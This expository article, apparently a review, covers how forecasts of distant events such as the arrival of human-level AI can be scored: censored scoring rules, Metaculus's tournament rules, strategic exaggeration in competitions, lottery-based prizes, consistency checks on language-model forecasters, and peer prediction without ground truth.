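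In principle, an organiser could pay forecasters now and ask for money back later. Suppose a forecaster who reports an extinction probability of r receives $1,000 × (2r − r²) now and owes $1,000 × 2r, plus interest, if humanity is still here in 2100. If the interest matches the forecaster's discount rate, a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to gain $1,000 × (2qr − r²), which is highest at r = q. Someone who believes 10% and reports it receives $190 and expects a 90% chance of having to repay $200 plus interest, so their expected gain is $10. If they reported 0% or 20% instead, their expected gain would be zero.

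This arrangement is a loan lasting most of a century. The organiser must collect from the forecaster or their heirs, and anyone who doesn't intend to repay does best by reporting 100% and taking the full $1,000. The forecaster must also value money before a catastrophe as much as money in a world that survives. The method could work for modest sums among people who trust each other, but a public tournament seems unlikely to use it.

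### Scoring at a date fixed in advance

An organiser can score a date forecast before the event happens by announcing a cut-off, such as the end of 2030, and using whatever is known on that day. Statisticians call an outcome censored when all they know is that it had not happened by the cut-off. Everybody receives their score on the same day, whether or not the event has happened, so discounting no longer favours early dates.

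In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) work out which scores remain proper when scoring stops at a fixed cut-off. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they work, a flood forecast may cover only seven days, and the river often stays below the flood level throughout. The methods for handling "never" also apply here. Log loss remains proper if "not yet" counts as one of the answers, and CRPS remains proper if the organiser stops adding up errors at the cut-off.

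Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. Each spreads that probability evenly over the four years from the start of 2027. Lower is better for both scores.

| Chance given by end of 2030 | Log loss, nothing by then | CRPS in years, nothing by then | Log loss, arrival at start of 2029 | CRPS in years, arrival at start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
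| 60% | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 1.71 |

If nothing has happened, the second forecaster scores clearly better, but the evidence in their favor is modest. They gave "not yet" a 90% chance, which is 2.25 times the 40% the first forecaster gave it. A reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now give the second about 69% of their trust.

**The cut-off leaves later dates untested.** The second forecaster would get the same score whether they put the remaining 90% on 2031 to 2035 or on the twenty-second century. No score could distinguish these two forecasts at the end of 2030, because they make identical predictions about everything the organiser can see by then. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that if doctors follow patients for only two years, any estimate of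 the chance of an event within five years relies on extrapolation.

The organiser can score the forecasts again at later cut-offs. Suppose the two forecasters gave 80% and 20% by the end of 2035, and the milestone has still not arrived by then. Their total log losses are now 1.61 and 0.22. The additional losses since 2030, 0.69 and 0.12, equal their losses on a separate question of whether a milestone that had not arrived by 2030 would arrive by 2035. An organiser can therefore pay in instalments, settling each period's question at the end of that period. Discounting makes later instalments worth less, but within each period it reduces the payments for "yes" and "no" by the same proportion, so honest reports remain optimal.

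**Scoring only the events that have happened rewards forecasts that are too early.** Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail after six months on average. One forecaster knew most of what determined each failure time and reported the correct distribution for the rest. Another had the same information but assumed that the remaining time would average half its true length. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the biased forecaster got a better (lower) average CRPS than the correct one, 0.24 months against 0.32. When the researchers scored every product and stopped the sum at six months, the correct forecaster did better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

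A review of old AI predictions that checked only the milestones that have since been reached would have the same flaw. It would leave out predictions whose dates have passed without the milestone being reached.

**A cut-off date interferes less with scoring percentiles than with scoring averages.** To score a reported percentile, the organiser replaces any date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself, in both the forecast and the outcome, and applies quantile loss. This method is proper but often uninformative. With a cut-off at the end of 2030, a forecaster whose quartiles are 2039, 2050 and 2065 gets the same score as one whose quartiles are 2060, 2080 and 2095. Survey organisers who want to learn something by 2030 should therefore ask directly for the probability that the event happens by then.

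No score can do the same for a mean. Suppose the cut-off is four years away. One forecaster gives 90% to an arrival in one year and 10% to an arrival in five, so their mean is 1.4 years. Another moves the 10% to 25 years, so their mean is 3.4 years. Both have the same expectations about what will happen before the cut-off, so under any score based on those observations, reporting 1.4 has the same expected score for both forecasters, and so does reporting 3.4.

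"Not yet" outcomes are still useful for scoring when there are many forecasts, but the arrival of human-level AI provides only one such case. Taggart and colleagues compared two Australian flood forecasting systems at eight river sites, using 665 forecast times. In over 81% of cases, the river did not reach even minor flood level within the week. One system still scored better, with an average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 3.29 hours against 3.74, where lower is better. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

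### What survival analysis got wrong

Medical statisticians have dealt with censored dates for decades because many patients are still alive when a study ends, but their field, survival analysis, still adopted several scores that reward the wrong forecast. In *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that log loss with a "not yet" term is proper even when the cut-off varies from patient to patient. They also showed that a published version of CRPS for censored dates, which its inventors had claimed was proper, is improper.

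That version stops adding up errors at the cut-off if the event has not happened by then, but continues past the cut-off if it has. Leaving probability for later dates therefore worsens the forecaster's score when the event comes early and doesn't improve it otherwise. If the cut-off is the end of 2030, someone who believes there is a 10% chance of the event by then gets the best expected score by reporting their honest curve up to that day and then jumping to 100%. In one example from Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution had an average loss of 3.88, while a false one had an average loss of only 1.65. The version that Taggart and colleagues recommend avoids this problem by stopping at the cut-off in both cases.

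Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four standard scores to censored dates and found that they are proper only under certain conditions. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a patient a median survival time of five years, but the patient leaves the study alive after three. The extended quantile loss treats the case as partly a death before the median and partly a death long after it. The score is proper only if this split is correct, and the correct split depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows.

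One workaround takes the split from the forecast being scored, so a forecast can influence its own score. Jonkers and colleagues tested five scores of this type in simulations where they knew the true distribution. Three of the five ranked the true forecast below all four rival forecasts designed to exploit the weights. The researchers' own scores ranked it first under all four patterns of censoring in the same comparison. These scores apply the cut-off to the forecast as well as to the outcome. When a patient's cut-off is unknown, they average over the possible cut-offs, using weights that don't depend on the forecast. The weights come from a model of when cut-offs happen, and the rankings were slightly less reliable when that model was wrong.

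Their guarantee requires the cut-off to be unrelated to the event date, after accounting for the information the forecaster was given. A date that the organiser fixes in advance always meets this requirement, but an accidental one may not. If a forecasting platform closed because slow progress had made people lose interest in AI, its closing date would be related to the arrival date, and scores calculated then could favour the wrong forecasters.

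### Why Metaculus counts the days after an early resolution as zero

Forecasters on Metaculus can update their forecasts for as long as a question is open, and the site averages their scores over time. If a question resolves early, the remaining days until its scheduled close count as zero, which users find puzzling. On the site's baseline score, where higher is better and a 50% forecast earns 0, a 90% forecast earns 85 points if the answer is yes. Someone who makes that forecast at the start of a five-year question receives an average of only 17 if the event happens after one year.

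Some questions can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Metaculus uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If scores were averaged only over the days the question was open, forecasters could start near 100% and lower their forecasts later. An early landing would give them a high average over a short period, and if there was no landing, many days of lower forecasts would dilute the early mistake.

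Suppose a question runs for two years, and the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and, if it hasn't, a 20% chance at the end of the second. The honest forecast during the first year is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the site averaged only over open days, the first-year forecast would make up the whole average when the event happened in the first year and half of it otherwise. "Yes" would carry a weight of 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ = 0.28, and "no" would carry 0.64 × ½ = 0.32. By the formula for weighted scores, the forecaster would score best by reporting 0.28/0.60, or 47%.

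When the second year counts as zero, the first-year forecast always makes up half of the average, so the weights are 0.18 and 0.32 and the best report is again 36%. In the second year, the honest forecast of 20% is the best report under both methods.

The distortion is larger for questions that can stay open longer. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the honest forecast at the start of a ten-year question is 40%. Averaging scores over the time the question is open would make 69% the best-scoring forecast for the first year if forecasters updated once a year. If they updated daily, the best-scoring forecast on the first day would be about 88%.

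Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report, so any other fixed number would work as well as zero. But under this rule a correct forecast earns little when the event comes soon, so people have less reason to work on a question they expect to resolve early.

### Nearer questions as a substitute

Organisers can also ask about events in the next few years that bear on the distant one, and score those forecasts as usual. Such a question is useful only if its answer would change the distant forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and some technical advance a 25% chance by 2029. They would raise the 50% to 80% if the advance happened and lower it to 40% if it didn't. Even with an indicator this strong, learning the answer would reduce the expected Brier loss on the 2050 question only from 0.25 to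 0.22.

Scoring the indicator tests the 25%, but nobody can check the 80% and the 40% until 2050. A forecaster could predict technical advances very well and still be badly wrong about what they lead to.

Karger and colleagues call proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". They propose measuring forecasters' skill at judging how much a nearer question would reveal about a distant outcome. Forecasters would be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments of this, which is a form of consensus scoring. The researchers acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and confined to the next one to five years.

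To measure how well indicators track later accuracy, researchers would need many distant questions that have since resolved, with indicators chosen beforehand. No such record exists for human-level AI. The simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows how a short record can mislead even when the near and distant questions concern the same event. In it, one forecaster had good information but consistently expected failures too late, while another had less information but used it correctly. The biased forecaster had the better CRPS with a six-month cut-off (0.38 months against 0.44) but the worse one with a twelve-month cut-off (0.94 against 0.92). A good record on nearer questions is therefore some reason to trust a distant forecast, but nobody can yet measure how strong a reason it is.

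### Consistency checks

Some forecasts are faulty whatever the outcome. If someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the probabilities add up to 110%. Replacing them with 45% and 55% lowers the total log loss by about 0.01 whichever way the question resolves. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this guaranteed improvement to measure inconsistency. They describe it as the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster. The measure doesn't depend on the outcome, so it can be calculated immediately, even for questions about 2100.

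They ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models, most of which answered thousands of sets of related questions. One check tests whether a forecaster gives the same probability when a question is reworded. Another tests whether conditional forecasts fit together. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 40% chance given A, the chance of both must be 20%. The researchers then compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that had resolved. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

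| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistency, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten combined. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency on conditional forecasts therefore seems to measure something about forecasting ability beyond general competence, although the sample of forecasters was small.

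Making forecasts more consistent may do little for their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its answers by looking for bets that would profit from their inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks it was correcting for, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. This may be because removing an inconsistency can leave most of the error in place. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, changing these to 45% and 55% makes them consistent but improves their combined Brier loss by only 0.005. If the event's true chance is 10%, both forecasts are still off by 35 percentage points.

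Newer models show the same pattern. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of reconciling forecasts on related questions from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. Moving the probabilities to a nearby consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to make them consistent, without special training, made the score 4.0% worse. The best method trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from combining evidence that the forecaster had used on one question and overlooked on another. The method needed past outcomes for training.

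Training a model for accuracy doesn't reliably make its forecasts consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on Paleka's consistency checks before and after training a small model to forecast. Violations fell by 75% on "A and B" questions and by 67% on questions where one event implies another, but rose by 46% on questions paired with their negations.

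The simplest consistency checks may also be getting less useful for telling good forecasters from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two of them, which test whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes fit together and whether a higher price threshold gets a lower probability than a lower one. A forecaster who knows about the checks can pass the ones for negation and rewording without any skill by answering 50% to every question. Two forecasters can also be perfectly consistent even though one expects human-level AI around 2035 and the other around 2095.

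The correlations in the table come from questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years.

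## Why can a proper score still reward dishonest forecasts in a competition?

Under a proper score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. But most contests give their prizes to the top-ranked forecasters, and an honest forecast may not give a contestant the best chance of winning one.

### One question and one prize

Suppose four people forecast whether an AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2030, and the person with the lowest Brier loss wins $1,000. Three of them honestly report 50%, 60% and 80%, and the fourth believes 70%. The highest report wins if the milestone arrives and the lowest wins if it doesn't, so a report of 70% can't win. Reporting 81% instead raises the fourth forecaster's expected loss only from 0.210 to 0.222, but raises their chance of the prize, by their own estimate, from zero to 70%. A forecaster who can't guess the other reports can report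 100%, which wins if the milestone arrives and nobody else reports 100%.

The rivals can reason the same way. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two forecasters who both play to win on a single question. Suppose one knows that the event has a 30% chance, while the other knows only that the chance is either 30% or 70%. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, the informed forecaster reports 0% and the other tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%. Neither reports what they believe, and the uninformed forecaster wins 40% of the time.

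Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) give the standard analysis of this problem in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*. They model forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They show that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, and explain how a decision maker who knows this can adjust the reports.

Some contestants deliberately submit forecasts that differ from their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modelled the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

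Exaggeration does not necessarily make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that a simple average is more accurate with strategic reports than with honest ones, under one model of what forecasters know. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make use of honest reports.

### Why the number of questions matters

If two forecasters predict five fair coin tosses, one giving heads a 50% chance every time and the other 60%, the second has the lower total loss whenever at least three tosses come up heads. This happens half the time, so we can't tell from their scores on five questions which forecaster is better.

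On questions like these, a ten-point error adds 0.01 per question to a forecaster's loss on average, while luck moves the difference between that loss and a perfect forecaster's by about 0.1 per question. Over many independent questions, the error's total effect grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the effect of luck grows only with its square root, and the two are equal at 100 questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) puts the chance that a forecaster with ten-point errors beats a perfect one at 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400. With many contestants, one of the weaker ones is more likely to get lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament was often not among the most accurate forecasters, even though nobody was trying to game the score.

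Exaggerating makes a contestant's score worse on average but more variable, which helps when luck decides the ranking. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a five-question contest between a perfect forecaster and 30 others, using Metaculus's scoring rule. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, not much above the 9.7% expected from pure chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Beyond about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

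But ten questions don't solve the problem if contestants can distort several forecasts. In another simulation, with 100 contestants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while skilled forecasters who made five of their forecasts overconfident did so about 15% of the time.

A contest on AI timelines provides even less evidence of who forecasts best, because the milestones leading up to human-level AI are far from independent. Faster progress would bring most of them forward together.

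**Why would a clear leader report dishonestly?** Monroe and colleagues prove that having many questions does not guarantee honest reports, contrary to a common assumption, because a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to hedge. Suppose the leader knows that each event has a 90% chance and every rival says 50%. If the leader reports 90% throughout, they win when more than 70% of the events happen, but if they report 70%, they win when more than 60% happen. The milder forecasts have a worse expected score but a better chance of winning.

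The leader gains less from hedging when there are more questions. With five events, the leader wins 92% of the time by honestly reporting 90%, and 99% of the time by reporting 69%. With 32 events, the leader already wins 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's reports well.

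### Rules on real platforms

Sempere and Lawsen examined the scoring rules forecasting sites used in 2021 and found incentive problems even for forecasters who cared only about their score. Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's Brier score only over the days a question was open. Metaculus avoids this flaw by counting the days after an early resolution as zero. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks.

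Good Judgment Inc, which runs the site, told them that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had raised the problem during the US government tournament where its forecasters became known, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. It also said that its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper score.

Averaging scores also encourages forecasters to avoid hard questions. A forecaster with an average Brier loss of 0.16 expects to raise that average, which is worse, by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Many of the most useful questions about AI fall in this range.

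Competition also discourages sharing. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize, required participants to publish at least three comments in its later rounds. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with money at stake, because sharing was against their interests.

### A lottery for every event

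One remedy is to award the prize by a lottery that gives better forecasts a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues show that honesty can be strictly best only if the award involves some randomness. Without a lottery, a report on a single yes-or-no question can win always, never, only on "yes" or only on "no". Because infinitely many reports share these four possibilities, many different reports must have exactly the same chance of winning. The same argument works for any finite number of questions.

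Their method starts with a lottery for each event. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning it is

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier loss − their own Brier loss).

Each of the n forecasters starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they did better than the others and falls if they did worse. The chances always add up to 1, and each stays between 0 and 2/n because the Brier loss runs from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to the four forecasters from the start of this section.

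| Report | Chance of winning if the milestone arrives | Chance of winning if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.2% | 31.2% |
| 60% | 24.2% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 28.2% | 18.2% |

The forecaster who believes 70% has a 25.5% chance of winning by reporting 70%. Reporting 81% would lower this to 25.2%, and reporting 100% to 23.3%. Honesty is best because the forecaster can't control the others' losses, and so can improve their chance only by lowering their own expected Brier loss. Witkowski and colleagues took this idea from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), whose rule pays each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores.

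With several events, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. Witkowski and colleagues call this I-ELF. They prove that honest reporting is strictly best and that the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

**Both guarantees require independence.** The first requires that learning how one event turned out, or what others forecast for it, would not change a contestant's beliefs about any other event or about others' forecasts for it. The second requires that the events be independent. AI questions rarely meet these conditions. For example, a surprisingly good result on one benchmark would lead most people to raise their forecasts for the next. When events are linked, a contestant may do better by reporting the probability they would assign if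 they knew that one more lottery win would decide the prize, instead of their actual belief.

The organiser can avoid that problem by choosing one event at random and awarding the prize using only that event's lottery. Honest forecasting is then strictly the best strategy, no matter how the events are linked. But with 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 2% chance of winning.

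**I-ELF needs very many events.** Suppose one perfect forecaster competes over 100 events against 99 who are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster expects to win two lotteries. The others expect to win about one each, but there are so many that one of them will probably win at least four.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) improved the proof for I-ELF and proposed an alternative. The alternative adds up each contestant's Brier losses and draws a single winner, with odds that fall exponentially as the total loss rises. If the odds fall slowly enough, no single forecast has much effect on who wins, so contestants have no reason to report probabilities far from what they believe. The table shows how many independent events are enough, under the paper's formulas, to guarantee a 95% chance that the winner among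 100 contestants has an expected Brier loss within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

| Method | Events that are enough |
|---|---|
| Lowest total loss wins, if everybody is honest | 1,500 |
| Single draw with exponential odds | 166,000 |
| I-ELF, improved proof | 444,000 |
| I-ELF, original proof | 17.6 million |

Fewer events might work in practice, since these are only upper limits. But the target is so loose that if one contestant is perfect, somebody who misses the true probability by 31 percentage points on every question still counts as close enough. With the single draw, contestants' reports should stay within one percentage point of their beliefs. The single draw's advantage over I-ELF grows with the number of contestants, because the number of events it needs increases only logarithmically.

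A competition needs even more events when the events are linked. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for the single draw when each event may be strongly linked to b others. The number of events required grows with the square of b, so doubling b quadruples it.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WOMAC*) know of no meaningful competition that has used either lottery. They attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of drawing a winner at random. Their method avoids a lottery by scoring each contestant against a combination of the other contestants' forecasts. The organiser chooses the combination that best fits the outcomes of the other questions, so the method still needs outcomes. On past forecasting data, it predicted contestants' later performance better than the usual ranking did, but they have not proved that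 it makes honesty the best strategy.

### Metaculus's scores and prizes

Metaculus uses two main scores, and higher is better on both. The baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The peer score compares a forecast with everybody else's. It is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. For dates and quantities, probability densities replace probabilities.

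If the milestone arrives, our four forecasters get peer scores of −33, −9, +12 and +30, from the lowest report to the highest. Peer scores always add up to zero, because any advantage one forecaster has over another counts equally against the other. Paying people in proportion to their peer scores would keep honesty optimal, for the same reason as in the event lottery.

But Metaculus can't charge people for negative scores, and it has a fixed prize pool to divide. Since March 2024, it has added up each forecaster's peer scores over a tournament, dropped anyone whose total is negative, and paid the rest in proportion to the squares of their totals. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with a $1,000 pool. Forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48, and two with negative totals receive nothing. Under the previous system, a single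 user sometimes won over 90% of the pool. Squaring encourages people to forecast every question and start early, since halving a total cuts the prize to roughly a quarter.

Metaculus describes this rule as "essentially proper" if the tournament has enough independent questions. With only one question, it encourages honesty no better than a single prize does. If everyone honestly forecasts 70%, all the totals are zero and nobody wins anything, but a forecaster who says 71% instead takes the entire pool if the event happens.

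More questions help because each one then has less effect on a forecaster's total. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% on the last question of a tournament, while everyone else says 50%. If they already have 1,200 points, they maximise their expected squared total by reporting about 72%. If they have only 100 points, they do best by reporting 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus allows. They would probably finish below zero if the event didn't happen, but under this rule a large negative total is no worse than a small one.

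Metaculus can meet its own condition more easily in some tournaments than in others. Its AI forecasting benchmark gives bots 300 to 500 questions per season, with a $50,000 prize pool. It also gives less weight to questions highly correlated with others in the tournament. A tournament about when human-level AI will arrive could not offer hundreds of independent questions.

Some rewards on Metaculus still depend on rank. The ACX 2024 Prediction Contest, which it ran for the blogger Scott Alexander, paid fixed prizes from $1,000 for first place to $200 for fifth. Metaculus noted that its other tournaments divide their prizes in a way that fits proper scoring. It also awards medals to the top 1%, 2% and 5% of forecasters, so people who care about status may have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts even when there is no financial incentive to do so.

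### Copying the community forecast

Contestants can also do well without making forecasts of their own. Sempere and Lawsen prove that if a contest compares each contestant's Brier loss with the average loss of the other forecasters, someone who copies the others' average forecast never has a higher loss than their average loss. Suppose two people report 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the copier's loss is 0.36, while the other two average 0.40. If it doesn't, the copier's loss is 0.16, while the others average 0.20. The copier's advantage is 0.04 either way, because squaring penalises large errors more than proportionately.

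Metaculus publishes a community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions. It is usually better than most of the individual forecasts behind it. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the community forecast on every question would have come first in one past tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have taken most of the money. Copied forecasts add no information, and they can also make the community forecast slower to respond to news.

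To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the community median at the start of many tournament questions. A bot can still report 50% until the median appears and then copy it. But when Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two tournaments, hiding the median for 20% to 30% of the time each question was open put the bot in the bottom half of the ranking. Some contests also use a "spot" score, which usually counts only the forecast standing when the hidden period ends, so copying the median later doesn't improve the score.

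Hiding the forecast conflicts with Metaculus's aim of giving the public the best available forecast. If a question opens now and closes in 2050, hiding the forecast for 20% to 30% of that time would keep it from the public for five to seven years. A shorter hidden period would give copiers more time to benefit, and a spot score would give forecasters no reason to update.

The peer score compares forecasters by how well they predicted the outcome, so it can't score forecasts that never resolve. The forecaster who said 80% has the highest peer score if our milestone arrives, and the one who said 50% has the highest if it doesn't. Until we know the outcome, the four reports show only how much the forecasters disagree. A consensus score would have to turn those reports into a reward without knowing whether the milestone arrived.

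## How can agreement between people replace a missing answer?

The simplest consensus score, called output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game that showed one image to two strangers and rewarded them when their descriptions matched. Nobody had to know the right description. The players couldn't talk to each other, so their best chance of matching was usually to describe what they saw.

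### Why matching hides unusual beliefs

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 such methods and gives the example of two players labelling a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises it as an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, does better to write just "lynx".

Paying people to agree also gives them a reason to hide ordinary bad news. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should suspect that the product is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If a website pays buyers whose reviews match the next buyer's, the dissatisfied buyer does best by claiming to be satisfied.

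The same would happen if a survey organiser asked in which decade human-level AI will arrive and paid respondents for matching each other's answers. A researcher whose unpublished results point to the 2020s would say the 2040s if they expected most colleagues to say that. The organiser would then learn nothing about the unpublished results, which were the reason to ask this researcher.

Output agreement rewards honesty only if each person thinks their own answer is also the other person's most likely answer. When this holds, two people are enough, and *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that they don't need to start with the same beliefs. But this condition fails for anyone who knows they hold a minority view, and Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, conclude that the method elicits only common knowledge. Honesty also isn't the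 highest-paying strategy, since *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) points out that people who all agree to send the same report each earn the maximum.

Paying people to match each other has still worked well in some experiments. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) cites one by Huang and Fu in which one group expected to be paid for answers similar to other people's, and another for answers similar to a set of reference answers. The first group was more accurate. Trying to match others leads to the same report as trying to be right when careful people tend to reach the same correct answer, but that hardly describes AI forecasting.

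### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues solve the dissatisfied buyer's problem with a method they call peer prediction. The organiser turns each person's report into a probability forecast of another person's report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the other person's actual report as the outcome.

Suppose a new training method is equally likely to lead to human-level AI or to a dead end. Several experts examine it separately. Each has an 80% chance of concluding "yes, it works" if the method works and a 30% chance if it is a dead end. The experts and the organiser know these numbers.

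An expert who concludes "yes" should now give the method a 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15) = 73% chance of working. The chance that a colleague also says "yes" is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 66%. An expert who concludes "no" gives the method a 22% chance of working and expects a colleague to say "yes" with probability 41%. The experts only have to say "yes" or "no". The organiser does the arithmetic and treats "yes" as a 66% forecast that the colleague will say "yes", and "no" as a 41% forecast.

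Under log loss, an expert who concluded "yes" and says so expects to lose

0.66 × (−ln 0.66) + 0.34 × (−ln 0.34) = 0.64.

Saying "no" would cost

0.66 × (−ln 0.41) + 0.34 × (−ln 0.59) = 0.77.

An expert who concluded "no" expects a log loss of 0.68 from reporting honestly and 0.81 from lying. Honesty does better because log loss is proper and each report is scored as the forecast that an expert with that conclusion would make. In the same way, a dissatisfied buyer's honest bad review is scored as a 54% forecast that the next buyer will be satisfied, so the buyer can do well without expecting the two reviews to match.

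The method works only if an expert's own conclusion changes what they expect colleagues to report. If half of all experts said "yes" whatever the true answer was, either report would imply the same forecast of colleagues' answers, and an expert could lie without lowering their expected payment. The method needs only a few people. Miller and colleagues assume at least three, so that the organiser can fund each person's payment from someone who can't influence it.

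Large enough stakes make it worthwhile for an expert to examine the method. In the example, an expert who skips the examination does best to say "yes" and expects to lose 0.72. One who examines the method and reports honestly expects to lose 0.66, which is 0.06 less. If the examination takes $300 worth of time, the organiser has to deduct about $5,000 per point of loss to make it worthwhile.

**The experts can all do better by always saying "yes" than by being honest.** Honesty is an equilibrium because it is each expert's best reply when the others are honest. But the example has other equilibria, and the experts do better in two of them.

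| What every expert does | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 0.41 |
| Always says "no" | 0.53 |
| Reports honestly | 0.66 |
| Reports the opposite of their conclusion | 0.67 |

If everybody always says "yes", each expert loses only −ln 0.66 = 0.41 without looking at the method. An expert who said "no" while the others said "yes" would lose 0.89. Researchers call such an equilibrium uninformative because the reports do not depend on what anybody found.

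Miller and colleagues have a partial remedy for experts who all agree to say "yes" every time. If the experts fund one another's payments, the payments always add up to zero. Experts who always say "yes" then each get nothing, which is also what equally well-informed honest experts get on average. This removes the extra pay for always saying "yes", although doing so still saves the experts the work of examining the method. The organiser can also pair each expert with a random colleague after all the reports are in, which makes it harder for a few experts to cheat the rest.

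Participants in experiments have found these equilibria without much help. Lehmann describes a test by Gao and colleagues (2014) on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each round, workers received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed them what each combination would pay. The workers soon began to coordinate on false reports that paid more. A comparison group on fixed pay told the truth more often.

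This is a real failure, but the experiment favoured fixed pay because telling the truth took no effort and the workers had many rounds to learn to coordinate. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions another study, from the same year, in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem.

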